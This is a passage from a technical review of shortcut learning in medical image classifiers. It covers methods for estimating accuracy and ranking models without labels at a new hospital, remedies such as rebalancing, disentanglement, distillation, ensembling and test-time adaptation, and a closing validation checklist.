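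Nobody has fully explained why the two lines coincide. They coincided for neural networks but not for other kinds of model, such as random forests, even when those models' agreements also formed a line.

### Confidence in the pneumonia example

The invented pneumonia example shows how a spurious feature can make the confidence-based methods fail. Lung opacity matches the diagnosis in 90% of cases at both hospitals. The scanner's tag appears on half of the images at each hospital, but it matches the diagnosis in 90% of cases at hospital A and only 50% at hospital B.

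Suppose that every model is perfectly calibrated at hospital A. The tag-only model is right for 90% of patients there, both with and without a tag, so it gives every prediction 90% confidence. Its confidence depends only on the tag, so it does the same at hospital B. The opacity-only model also gives every prediction 90% confidence at both hospitals, and both models call half of the patients positive. But the tag-only model is right for 50% of hospital B's patients and the opacity-only model for 90%. No rule that uses only one model's confidences can distinguish them, because both models give the same confidences.

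The model that uses both signs does give a warning. At hospital A, the signs agree with each other in 82% of cases, and in 81 of every 82 such cases they match the diagnosis. The model's confidence is therefore 98.8% when the signs agree and 50% when they disagree, which averages to its true accuracy:

0.82 × 98.8% + 0.18 × 50% = 90%.

At hospital B, the signs agree in only 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 50% of cases, so the average falls to

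0.5 × 98.8% + 0.5 × 50% = 74.4%.

The true accuracy is 70%. The estimate is too high because the model is now right in only 90% of the cases where the signs agree, but its confidence in them is still 98.8%. Even so, the hospital would know from a fall from 90% to 74% that something was wrong.

The next table compares the three methods at hospital B. Many predictions in this example have the same confidence, so thresholded confidence must break ties at random. For the model that uses both signs, the threshold has to pass 90% of hospital A's cases, made up of all of the 82% where the signs agree and four ninths of the 18% where they disagree. At hospital B the same rule passes 50% + 4/9 × 50% = 72%.

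| Model | True accuracy | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | Thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opacity only | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Tag only | 50% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Both signs | 70% | 74% | 74% | 72% |

A method that used the images as well as the confidences could still fail to identify the more accurate model. At hospital B, each of the four combinations of opacity and tag appears in a quarter of the patients. At a different hospital, the tag might still match the diagnosis in 90% of cases but opacity in only 50%, perhaps because many patients have other lung diseases. Each combination would again appear in a quarter of the patients, so the unlabelled data would be identical at the two hospitals, but the accuracies of the tag-only and opacity-only models would be swapped. Guessing which model to trust requires knowing that pneumonia clouds the lungs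 and that tags have nothing to do with it.

Garg and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose a developer knows everything about the labelled data at hospital A and the unlabelled data at hospital B. The developer can work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy at B only if this knowledge, together with assumptions about the shift, determines the probability of each label for every new image. Those probabilities would also give the developer the best possible predictor for B, so estimating accuracy is in this sense as hard as solving the task at B.

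Some assumptions make the problem solvable. Under covariate shift, the mix of images changes but the probability of disease given an image does not. Under label shift, the disease becomes more or less common, but images of sick patients look the same as before, as do images of healthy patients. If hospital B has more cloudy X-rays, a cloudy X-ray means pneumonia as often as before under covariate shift, but more often under label shift if pneumonia has become more common. Garg and colleagues show that a method that is right under one assumption can be wrong under the other, even with the same unlabelled data. The change in the tag fits neither assumption, because it alters both the probability of disease given an image and what images of sick patients look like.

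### Garg's theorem

Thresholded confidence can nevertheless estimate accuracy exactly under some changes in a spurious correlation. Garg and colleagues prove this for a simple task adapted from Nagarajan and colleagues. Each input has a sound feature and a spurious feature. The sound feature always has the same sign as the label, and its size is uniformly distributed between γ and c. The spurious feature is +1 or −1 and matches the label with probability p at hospital A and p′ at hospital B. A linear classifier multiplies the sound feature by w_inv and the spurious feature by w_sp, adds the results, and predicts the sign of the total. Its confidence increases with the total's distance from zero.

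Under the theorem, if w_inv is positive, thresholded confidence converges on the true accuracy at hospital B for any p′. If w_sp is also positive, the two features push the total in the same direction whenever the spurious feature matches the label, so the classifier is right and confident. All its errors and all the cases below the threshold occur where the features conflict. A change in p only changes how common these conflicts are, so the number of errors and the number of low-confidence cases rise or fall by the same factor.

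For example, suppose both weights are 1, the sound feature's size is spread evenly from 0.5 to 2, and the spurious feature matches the label in 90% of hospital A's cases. The classifier is wrong when the features conflict and the sound one is smaller than 1, which happens in a third of conflicting cases, so its accuracy at hospital A is 96.7%. The matching threshold is 0.25, because a third of conflicting cases have totals within 0.25 of zero. If the spurious feature matches the label in only 50% of hospital B's cases, the accuracy and the share of cases above the threshold both fall to 83.3%.

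The condition on w_inv excludes classifiers like the tag-only model. If w_inv is zero, every total is equally far from zero, so confidence cannot distinguish conflicts from other cases.

The theorem also requires the sound feature to behave as it did before. If its largest values disappear at the new hospital, perhaps because patients there have milder disease, the estimate can be too high. Suppose the sound feature never exceeds 1 at hospital B in the example above. The classifier is then wrong in every conflict, and its accuracy is 50%. Only half of the conflicts fall below the threshold, however, so the estimate is 75%.

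A hospital can't easily tell whether its model meets the condition, and a positive weight in a linear classifier has no exact counterpart in a deep network. There is also evidence that spurious features keep a network's confidence high when it should fall. *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2021) used networks trained to classify birds to test whether confidence and similar signals could identify images with a familiar background but no bird. It set the cut-off to accept 95% of ordinary bird images. The cut-off also accepted an average of about 60% of the images without birds when bird type and background were unrelated in training, and 74% when they matched 90% of the time. Detecting such images is a different task from estimating accuracy, but both depend on confidence falling when the sound feature is missing.

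### Why variety among the models matters

Comparing several models' predictions can reveal a problem that one model's confidence doesn't show, but only if the models rely on different features. In the pneumonia example, two models that use only the tag agree on every patient at both hospitals. Using their agreement to estimate accuracy therefore gives an estimated accuracy of 100% at hospital B, where both models are right half the time.

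A tag-only model and an opacity-only model agree exactly when the two signs do, which is in 82% of cases at hospital A and 50% at hospital B. The disagreement at hospital B limits the models' accuracy there, without any assumption about the shift. Their error rates must add up to at least 50%, the share of cases on which they disagree, so their average accuracy can't exceed 75% (it is actually 70%).

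Agreement still doesn't show which model is failing. Suppose the hospital adds the model that uses both signs and guesses when they disagree. It agrees with each of the other two in 91% of hospital A's cases and 75% of hospital B's. On the probit scale, the line through the agreement rates has a slope of 1.59 and an intercept of −1.45. All three models are right for 90% of hospital A's patients, so both ALine methods estimate 72% for each of them at hospital B. That is close to their average accuracy there, but it is 22 points too high for the tag-only model and 18 points too low for the opacity-only model. The methods can't give these two models different estimates, because both agree with the third model equally often.

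The worst case is a group in which every model relies on the tag. Suppose each model follows the tag except in a small, random set of cases, ranging from 1% of cases for the best model to 10% for the worst. Any two models then agree as often at hospital B as at hospital A, so their agreement rates lie exactly on a line with a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0, and ALine predicts no loss of accuracy. A model that departs from the tag in 5% of cases has an accuracy of 86% at hospital A. ALine estimates that it will also have an accuracy of 86% at hospital B, but its true accuracy there is 50%. Checking whether the agreement rates form a line would wrongly suggest that the estimate is reliable, because the fit is perfect.

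Liang and colleagues found a similar problem in real networks. For each dataset, they took the 500 models whose minority accuracy they had plotted against majority accuracy, and plotted the models' agreement on the two groups in the same way. Agreement matched accuracy almost perfectly in the three datasets without a spurious correlation, but followed a separate curve above the accuracy curve in the three with one. The models had learned similar shortcuts, so they agreed on many wrong answers. An agreement-based method would therefore systematically overestimate accuracy on these datasets.

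These 500 models varied in architecture, settings and length of training, but such variety evidently doesn't guarantee that models rely on different features. However, the agreements formed a curve rather than a straight line, so a developer who checked the plot might have noticed a problem.

Retrained copies of a model from an underspecified pipeline may disagree at hospital B, which is a warning that some predictions are wrong. But copies that share a structural failure make the same errors, so they can agree even when they are wrong. Methods that estimate accuracy from agreement are therefore least reliable when the training data contain the strongest shortcuts.

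The source of randomness matters too, especially when all the models start from one pretrained network. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) fine-tuned large pretrained models and varied either the random starting weights of the new last layer, the order of the training data, or the subset of data used. Only varying the starting weights produced agreement that followed the accuracy line, so agreement-based estimates were accurate for those models but not for the ones that differed only in their data. A hospital that just reshuffled the training data could get models too similar to give an accurate estimate.

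### Error figures on medical images

Baek and colleagues included Camelyon17, the tumour-detection dataset with an unseen hospital. The next table compares their results with those of a recent study of skin lesions. All figures are mean absolute errors in percentage points.

| Method | Tumour tissue (Baek and colleagues) | Skin lesions (Li and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 13.3 | 20.8 |
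| Difference of confidences | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Thresholded confidence | 11.9 | 8.3 |
| Agreement of two models | 6.8 | not tested |
| ALine-D | 5.5 | not tested |
| MOVAL | not tested | 3.9 |

On Camelyon17, ID agreement explained only 23% of the variance in OOD agreement, and ID accuracy explained 26% of the variance in OOD accuracy. Developers who ran the check would therefore have had reason not to rely on ALine, although ALine still did better than the alternatives. Its average error of 5.5 points is about as large as the standard deviation in accuracy that *WILDS* reports between copies of one model at the unseen hospital, which was 6.4 or 4.9 points depending on how the models were selected. A hospital could use estimates with errors that large to detect a large fall in accuracy, but they would help little in choosing between retrained copies.

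In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (October 2026) trained a network on one public collection to distinguish seven kinds of skin lesion, and tested it on seven datasets from other institutions. The network's average confidence differed from its accuracy by 20.8 points, or 11.0 after temperature scaling.

Their own tool, MOVAL, calibrates each predicted class separately, because a network that has seen many harmless moles and few melanomas tends to be overconfident about the common class and underconfident about the rare one. For thresholded confidence, MOVAL finds one threshold per class. That alone reduced the error from 8.3 to 6.0 points, and adding temperature scaling reduced it to 4.7. MOVAL then averages the results of several calibrated methods, which reduced the error to 3.9 points.

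Li and colleagues chose a different combination of methods for each task and type of measurement. A hospital that had to choose one in advance might get less accurate estimates. The error also varied widely between the seven skin datasets, with an average of 3.9 points and a spread of 3.8.

Accuracy was also the easiest quantity to estimate. Across three classification tasks, MOVAL's estimates were off by an average of 15.8 points for sensitivity (the share of cases of a condition that the model detects) and 24.1 points for precision (the share of positive predictions that are right). Two of the three tasks used ordinary photographs with artificially rare classes, so these figures are not purely medical. But a cancer clinic usually cares more about missed melanomas than about overall accuracy, and a 16-point error in sensitivity would be too large for most decisions.

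MOVAL also estimates Dice scores for models that outline structures in scans. Its average error was 0.034 for heart scans, compared with 0.071 for the best earlier method. For prostate scans and brain lesions together, its average error was 0.077, compared with 0.161. Many of these tests used artificially altered images.

Li and colleagues designed MOVAL for acquisition shifts, in which the scanner or imaging protocol changes but the relationship between the image and the correct answer mostly stays the same. They recommend that users make sure both sites label the disease in the same way and have similar patients. The pneumonia data from Mount Sinai and the NIH would meet neither condition. Li and colleagues also warn that the calibration may not transfer if the relationship between confidence and correctness changes qualitatively, as it does for the tag-only model at hospital B. The skin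 datasets may contain shortcuts such as surgical ink, but the study did not test shortcuts separately, so the results don't show how much of the error came from them.

Once hospitals have some labels, they can also examine the cases in which a model is confident but wrong. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) does this for chest X-rays from different hospital systems, using heatmaps to see which parts of the image the model relied on when it made these errors.

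### Choosing a model without labels

A hospital may only want to know which of several models will do best on its images. Ranking models can be easier than estimating their accuracy, because a method that overestimates every model's accuracy by 10 points still ranks them correctly.

In August 2026, Larrea, Mansilla and Ferrante (2026), in *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift*, tested a ranking method on six pretrained models that can detect pneumonia on chest X-rays. It uses an existing framework called SUDO. For each model, it divides the new hospital's images into groups by the predicted probability of pneumonia, and then does the following for each group:

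1. Label every image in the group negative, add known positive images from the original hospital, and train a simple classifier to separate the two.
2. Label every image in the group positive, add known negative images from the original hospital, and train another classifier.
3. Test both classifiers on held-out labelled images from the original hospital and subtract one AUC from the other.

If nearly all the images in a group are negative, labelling them negative should produce a much better classifier than labelling them positive. A large difference in either direction therefore suggests the model has put similar patients together, and a difference near zero suggests a mixed group. The method combines the differences into one score per model.

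Larrea and colleagues used three labelled datasets in turn as the original hospital and a fourth, PadChest, as the new one. They trained a small classifier on top of each of six pretrained models. In all three cases, the estimated ranking of the models had a Spearman correlation of 0.943 with their true ranking by AUC on PadChest, which means the two rankings differed only in the order of one adjacent pair.

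Ranking the models by their AUC at the original hospital did about as well as SUDO when that hospital had plenty of labels, with correlations of 1.000, 0.943 and 0.829 for the three datasets. SUDO did better when labels were scarce. With 100 held-out images from the NIH dataset, its average correlation was 0.911, compared with 0.749 for the original hospital's AUC. When the researchers used the pretrained models without further training, the original hospital's AUC gave the better ranking for two of the three datasets.

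These results come from one disease, one new dataset and six models, one of which was a general-purpose model that always came last. The researchers also selected PadChest images so that pneumonia was as common as in the original dataset. They describe this as an experimental control that the method doesn't require, but a hospital without labels couldn't select images this way, and the method might do worse if prevalence changed.

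Larrea and colleagues did not test shortcuts either, and the pneumonia example suggests that SUDO could miss one. In their main experiment, the simple classifiers use only features taken from the model being assessed. A tag-only model's features contain only the tag. At hospital B, half of the tagged images come from sick patients, but the classifiers are tested on images from hospital A, where the tag still predicts the diagnosis. Labelling the tagged images from hospital B positive gives an AUC of 0.9, and labelling them negative gives 0.1. The opacity-only model produces the same difference of 0.8, so SUDO would rank the two models as equal.

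Another approach ranks models by how much their predictions change after a small disturbance. Talks, Marchesini and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Source-Free Ranking of Biomedical Segmentation Models Under Distribution Shift*, use it for models that outline cells and other structures. They add noise to the image or switch off parts of the network at random, and compare the new outline with the original one. One version of the score is

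consistency = 1 − (changed pixels / all pixels that either outline includes).

The method assumes that a model suited to the new images separates the structures by a wide margin, so a small disturbance changes its labels for few pixels. Talks and colleagues report that the resulting rankings correlate strongly with the true ones, and that the method reproduced the ranking of entries in a public competition on dental scans. But consistency does not guarantee that a model uses sound features. A bright tag in the corner of an X-ray is easier to recognise through noise than faint cloudiness in the lungs, so a classifier that relied on the tag could be more consistent than one that relied on the cloudiness.

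## What reduces the harm?

In-distribution data can't show which of several equally accurate models will work at a new hospital, so a remedy needs other information. This might come from patients in whom the usual correlation fails, a small set of clean images, an expert, or the new hospital itself. The available methods differ mainly in which of these they need.

Choosing a different model is enough only when the failure comes from underspecification. If the failure is structural, the developers have to change the data or the training objective, and may have to accept a lower score at hospital A.

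### Data that break the correlation

In the pneumonia example, the most direct remedy is to collect data from more patients whose tag and diagnosis don't match. Once the tag is as common among healthy patients as among sick ones, it no longer helps predict pneumonia, and the best predictor can ignore it. This remedy works for both structural failures and underspecified ones.

Adding hospitals can have the same effect, but it can also hide the problem. Suppose the tag matches the diagnosis in 95% of cases at hospital A and 5% at hospital C, where staff use the tagged scanner mainly for healthy patients. In a pooled dataset with equal numbers from each, the tag matches in 50% of cases and looks harmless. But a model that can recognise the hospital can follow the tag at A and do the opposite at C, and it will be right 95% of the time at both. This is a realistic risk, because Zech's networks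 recognised hospitals almost perfectly. Developers should check how a feature relates to the diagnosis within each hospital as well as in the pool.

Pooling images from different hospitals can also create a shortcut if the disease is more common at one of them. Müller and Berens (2026) discuss this risk in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* and note that carefully selecting images has improved OOD performance even when it made the dataset smaller.

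If nobody can collect more patients, developers can give the existing exceptions more weight. They need a record of the tag for every image, and the exceptions have to exist. Suppose the tag matches the diagnosis in a share p of n patients, and the developers weight the data so that matching and mismatching patients count equally in total. The standard formula for the effective sample size gives

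effective number of patients = 4np(1 − p).

Suppose 1,000 patients are reweighted so that those whose tag matches their disease status count as much in total as those whose tag doesn't. The effective sample size is 190 if the tag matches in 95% of patients and about 40 if it matches in 99%. If it matches in all of them, the effective sample size is zero, because no patient distinguishes the tag from the disease, so no weighting scheme can separate their effects.

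LaBonte and Muthukumar's 2026 theorem shows that when exceptions to the shortcut are very rare, ordinary SGD can fail to learn the sound rule even from enough data. The theorem doesn't cover training that gives the exceptions extra weight, so reweighting might still remove the shortcut and is worth trying.

### Separating the spurious feature inside the network

Feature disentanglement tries to keep information about a known spurious feature out of the part of the network that makes the diagnosis. Müller and Berens compared several versions of it. In most of them, the network turns each image into a short list of numbers and splits the list in two. One part, z₁, predicts the diagnosis, and the other, z₂, predicts the spurious feature. Training minimises

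classification loss + λ · D(z₁, z₂),

where D measures how strongly the two parts depend on each other and λ sets the weight of this penalty. One choice of D is distance correlation, which is zero only if the parts are statistically independent. Another is mutual information, which a second network estimates during training. The benchmark also includes an adversarial method, in which a classifier tries to recover the spurious feature from the network's internal features while the network learns to prevent it.

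The benchmark has two medical tasks. The first is to detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) on CheXpert X-rays, with the patient's sex as the spurious feature. The second is to detect drusen (small deposits under the retina) on OCT scans, with a filter that imitates scanner noise as the spurious feature. For both tasks, Müller and Berens selected training images so that the spurious feature matched the diagnosis 95% of the time. They then tested the models on the original test images and on a set with the correlation reversed. The table gives average AUCs over five training runs, each on a different portion of the data.

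| Training method | Effusion, original | Effusion, reversed | Drusen, original | Drusen, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Adversarial | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

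Rebalancing means repeating images from the rare combinations, such as women with effusion if most of the training cases were men. On the X-rays, rebalancing alone produced almost all of the improvement. The more elaborate methods gained at most 0.01 over it on the reversed set, far less than the variation between runs. On the retinal scans, adding distance correlation to rebalancing raised the AUC from 0.90 to 0.98.

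Distance correlation did little for the X-rays on its own, probably because its two goals conflict. If sex and diagnosis match in 95% of the training images, two parts that predict them correctly can't also be independent. Rebalancing removes the conflict. The mutual-information penalty did well without rebalancing, but training with it on the X-rays took 52 minutes, compared with three minutes for distance correlation with rebalancing.

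The two tasks also seem to illustrate the two causes of failure. In data like the X-ray training set, ranking patients by sex alone gives an AUC of 0.95, while the best models reached only 0.88 on the original test images. An ordinary ID test would therefore favour the shortcut, which makes the failure structural. On the retinal scans, a network could reach 0.99 without help from the filter. The ordinary models' AUC on the reversed set varied more between runs for the retinal scans (standard deviation 0.15) than for the X-rays (0.04). Underspecification would produce such a spread, although the runs also differed in their training images.

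All these methods need a label for the spurious feature on every training image. Hospitals record sex, but they rarely record shoulder position or image sharpness. The methods also helped less when the correlation was weaker. On the retinal scans, they clearly improved results only once the filter matched the diagnosis in about 90% of training images, though some methods already helped on the X-rays at 70% to 85%. Müller and Berens also point out that removing one shortcut may lead a network to use another.

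### Learning from a small clean dataset

A developer who can't label the spurious feature in every image may still be able to assemble a few hundred images without it. In *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) use such a set to train a "specialist teacher" network. A second network, the student, then learns to imitate the teacher while training on the large dataset that contains the spurious feature.

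The student imitates the teacher's intermediate layers as well as its final answers. The researchers attach a small classifier, called a probe, to several layers of each network. The student's loss is

ordinary classification loss + Σ αᵢ · KL(pᵢ, qᵢ),

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the diagnostic probabilities from the student's and teacher's probes at layer i, KL measures how far apart they are, and αᵢ is a weight. The intermediate layers matter because different shortcuts show up at different depths. Networks trained with a noise pattern as a shortcut were overconfident from the earliest layers, while those trained with a small square became so only in later ones.

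Boland and colleagues added these shortcuts to CheXpert X-rays and to photographs of skin lesions from the ISIC 2017 collection. They trained the teacher on 20% of the original images, about 580 images for the X-rays, and removed those images from the student's training data. The tasks were to detect collapsed lungs in the X-rays and malignant lesions in the photographs.

The next table shows the gap in sensitivity between cases that fit the training correlation and cases that contradict it. A gap of 1 means a model detects every case of the first type and none of the second, or the reverse. The shortcut matched the diagnosis in 95% of the training images. The middle column shows the best of six competing methods.

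| Images and artificial shortcut | Ordinary training | Best competing method | Specialist teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays, noise | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| X-rays, square in a fixed place | 0.91 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| X-rays, square in a random place | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Skin, noise | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Skin, square in a fixed place | 0.86 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Skin, square in a random place | 0.70 | 0.13 | 0.05 |

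The method also worked when the correlation was perfect and reweighting had no exceptions to use. In that case, with the fixed square on X-rays, the gap was 0.08 with a teacher and 1.00 with ordinary training. The clean images supplied information missing from the contaminated data. Because the competing methods learned from the contaminated data, part of the teacher's advantage may come from access to clean images. The advantage was smaller when correlations were weaker. When noise matched the diagnosis in 75% of the X-rays, the gap was 0.36 with a teacher and 0.45 without.

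Developers would find it much harder to assemble clean images in practice. Boland and colleagues added the squares and noise to the other images themselves, so they knew that the teacher's images had none. Many real X-rays of a collapsed lung show a chest drain, and a teacher trained on such images could pass that shortcut on to the student. The method removes the need to label every image, but somebody still has to know which features a clean image should lack. A further test used brain scans with subtler changes in shape, but both the scans and the changes were synthetic.

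### Training different models and choosing between them

When the near-optimal set already contains a sound model, developers still need to find it. Retraining with new random seeds may not help, because simplicity bias can lead every copy to the same shortcut. In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney and colleagues instead train several models at once and penalise any two that respond to the same features.

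The penalty is like the one for the Camelyon17 classifiers, but it compares the models' input gradients, ∇f, which show how a small change in each pixel would change the output. It is the squared cosine of the angle between two gradients:

(∇f₁ · ∇f₂)² / (|∇f₁|² |∇f₂|²).

It is 1 when the gradients point along the same line and 0 when they are at right angles (orthogonal).

For the earlier severity score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is the pair of weights (w₁, w₂). The cloudiness-only model (1, 0) and the tag-only model (0, 1) have orthogonal gradients and so a penalty of zero, which means training could produce these two models. But (3, −2) and (0.4, 0.6) are also orthogonal, and both models predict perfectly at hospital A. At hospital B, where there are no tags, the first triples every score and the second cuts every score by 60%. Orthogonality therefore guarantees that the models differ,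 but not that any of them will predict well at a new hospital.

The penalty could also have no practical effect on real images. An image has many thousands of pixels, so two models could satisfy the penalty by responding to different patterns of isolated pixels that never occur in photographs, and still agree on every real image. Teney and colleagues therefore add a second penalty, which keeps each gradient close to the directions in which natural images vary. They learn these directions from unlabelled images, ideally including the kind the model will be used on. In the severity example, tag brightness and cloudiness always change together at hospital A, so its images vary in only one direction. Two orthogonal models need a second direction, which images from hospital B supply.

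Teney and colleagues applied the method to artificial collages, questions about photographs and the tumour images in Camelyon17, and report finding models with better OOD performance than those from ordinary training. The method can also combine useful features from several of the models into one. Developers don't need to identify the shortcut before training, but they need some way to choose a model afterwards, such as testing on labelled OOD cases or using an expert's knowledge of the task.

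A hospital may need very few labels to choose between models if the models differ substantially. At hospital B, the opacity-only and tag-only models disagree on half of the patients, and the opacity-only model is right in 90% of those cases. If an expert labels five of those cases and the hospital picks the model that was right more often, it will choose the better model over 99% of the time.

Choosing between retrained copies with similar accuracy is much harder. Suppose one copy is two points more accurate than another and they disagree on 10% of patients. The better copy is right in only 60% of those disagreements. The hospital would need to label about 65 disagreements, drawn from about 650 patients, for a 95% chance of picking the better copy. Labelling only disagreements saves effort in both cases, but it doesn't show how accurate the chosen model is, because both models could be wrong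 about many of the patients they agree on.

### Averaging several models

Averaging the models avoids having to choose one. In *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023) argue that averaging works by spreading a prediction over many spurious features, so that no single one has much influence.

Lin and colleagues give the example of a task with three answers: camel, cow and dog. Two models both use the animal's shape, but one also uses the background and the other the fur. In an unusual picture, a dog with brown fur stands on grass. The first model gives "dog" a score of 0.4 and "cow" 0.6, because cows usually stand on grass. The second gives "dog" 0.4 and "camel" 0.6, because camels usually have brown fur. Both are wrong, but averaging their scores gives the right answer, with 0.4 for "dog" and 0.3 for each of the others.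 Lin and colleagues also averaged the weights of a pretrained network with those of a fine-tuned version, and the averaged network was right about many real pictures that both of the originals got wrong.

Suppose that in a new setting each spurious feature points to each of the two wrong animals in 20% of pictures, so each model alone is wrong in 40%. With the same scores, the average of the two models is wrong only when both features point to the same wrong animal. If the features fail independently, this happens in 0.2² + 0.2² = 8% of pictures. If both models use the background, the average is still wrong in 40%.

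Averaging helps less when there are only two possible answers, as in many medical tasks. If two models both wrongly classify a patient as healthy, the average of their probabilities will also be wrong. Averaging can still help when one model is right and the other is wrong. With two answers instead of three in the calculation above, the average would be wrong in 0.4² = 16% of cases.

Averaging fails when the models share a shortcut, which is likely if the failure is structural or the models start from the same pretrained network. Pohjonen's team averaged five networks, but badly chosen negatives still harmed their COVID-19 detectors. Lin and colleagues themselves note that an average of ordinary models may fail in the worst case. Averaging can also fail if one model is much more confident than the rest and dominates the result. Reducing the fine-tuned network's overconfidence before averaging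 raised the combined model's accuracy by about 1.9 points on five variants of ImageNet.

### Adapting a model at the new hospital

Test-time adaptation changes a model after installation, using the new hospital's unlabelled images. Many versions make the model's predictions more certain (lower in entropy) by adjusting the network's normalisation layers, which rescale its internal signals.

Minimizing entropy is itself an underspecified objective, because a model can become certain of wrong answers as well as right ones. In *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran an existing method, DeYO, five times on blurred ImageNet photographs with different random seeds. The final entropy barely varied, from 0.241 to 0.249, but accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%.

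Their remedy is to adapt three copies of the normalisation layers and average their predictions. A penalty discourages the copies from having similar input gradients, much as in the method of Teney and colleagues. On artificially corrupted photographs that arrived one at a time, a Transformer's average accuracy was 29.9% without adaptation, 60.6% with DeYO, 62.2% with three copies but no penalty, and 63.1% with the penalty added. Averaging therefore accounts for more of the gain over DeYO than the penalty does. Using three copies also roughly triples the computation needed for each prediction.

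The new method isn't always the most accurate. On a mixture of corruptions, a ResNet-50 reached 34.4% accuracy with it and 38.1% with an older method, SAR. Adaptation can also make predictions much worse. When the mix of labels changed over time, DeYO reduced the same network's accuracy on foggy images from 33.6% to 1.0%. With three copies and the gradient penalty, accuracy was 15.8%, still less than half the accuracy without adaptation.

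None of the datasets was medical, and the pneumonia example gives some reason for caution about shortcuts. The predictions of the model that uses both opacity and the tag are uncertain when the two disagree, which happens for half of hospital B's patients. Adaptation can lower the entropy equally well by making the model always follow the opacity, which gives 90% accuracy, or always follow the tag, which gives 50%. If one copy of the model does each, their averaged predictions are uncertain again and accuracy returns to about 70%. Keeping several copies therefore protects against the worst outcome here but doesn't produce the best one. Adaptation wouldn't help a model that uses only the tag, because it would only make the model's tag-based predictions more certain.

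### Larger models and more data

*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a large enough model, trained on enough varied data, stops using shortcuts without any special remedy. It tested 15 vision-language models, which answer questions about images and are trained on huge general datasets.

They began with multiple-choice questions about everyday photographs that GPT-4o, one of the models, had answered incorrectly. GPT-4o and human reviewers helped them identify errors that seemed to be caused by a misleading feature, such as an umbrella that suggests rain in a sunny scene. They then generated matching images with and without that feature, and kept a question only if the feature lowered accuracy by at least 30 points in one of three models. This left 124 correlations, each with one original photograph and ten synthetic ones. The table shows accuracy for some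 of the models, with their size in billions of parameters where the developer has published it.

| Model | Misleading photographs | Misleading synthetic images | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 11 billion | 37.9% | 42.6% | 73.1% |
| Llama 3.2, 90 billion | 31.5% | 38.1% | 78.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 33.9% | 42.8% | 79.8% |
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion | 37.9% | 42.4% | 77.6% |
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
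| Random guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

No model beat random guessing on the original photographs, but the researchers had selected those photographs for being difficult. Comparing models within each family is more informative. The larger Llama model was better on ordinary questions but worse on both misleading sets, and the larger Qwen model had no consistent advantage.

Targeted training helped much more than model size. After fine-tuning on synthetic images with misleading features, the smaller Qwen model's accuracy on the misleading photographs rose from 35.2% to 78.4%, even though the fine-tuning data didn't contain the correlations used in the test. But its performance on ordinary questions fell by 14%, evidently because the misleading features were useful most of the time.

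The test dates from June 2025 and contains no medical images, so its scores can't be applied to newer models or to X-rays. It does show that models still relied on shortcuts at that time, despite their scale. More data helps if it contains more exceptions to the shortcut, but not if it only repeats the same correlation.

### An order of work for validating an imaging model

Most of these remedies depend on finding the shortcut first, so validation should start before training:

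1. **List the suspects.** Ask radiographers and doctors what differs between sites, scanners, departments and treated and untreated patients. Within each site, check how each feature relates to the diagnosis.
2. **Repair the data.** Collect exceptions where a correlation is strong, and rebalance if there are enough of them. Keep all images of one patient in the same part of the data.
3. **Set whole sites aside.** Use one unseen hospital to choose between models and a different one for the final test.
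4. **Retrain the model.** Vary every source of randomness at once, and compare only copies with similar ID performance. Ten copies will often miss a failure that affects one seed in 20.
5. **Run stress tests.** Divide the results by each suspected feature, and edit the feature directly where possible. If some copies pass, choose among them. If all fail, return to the data or the training objective, whether or not the failure is structural.
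6. **Label a random sample at the hospital that will use the model.** Estimate accuracy, sensitivity and calibration from it. If the hospital also needs labels to choose between models, use separate patients for that.
7. **Repeat the checks after installation.** A new scanner, protocol or version of the model can change which features are reliable and which patients get wrong results.
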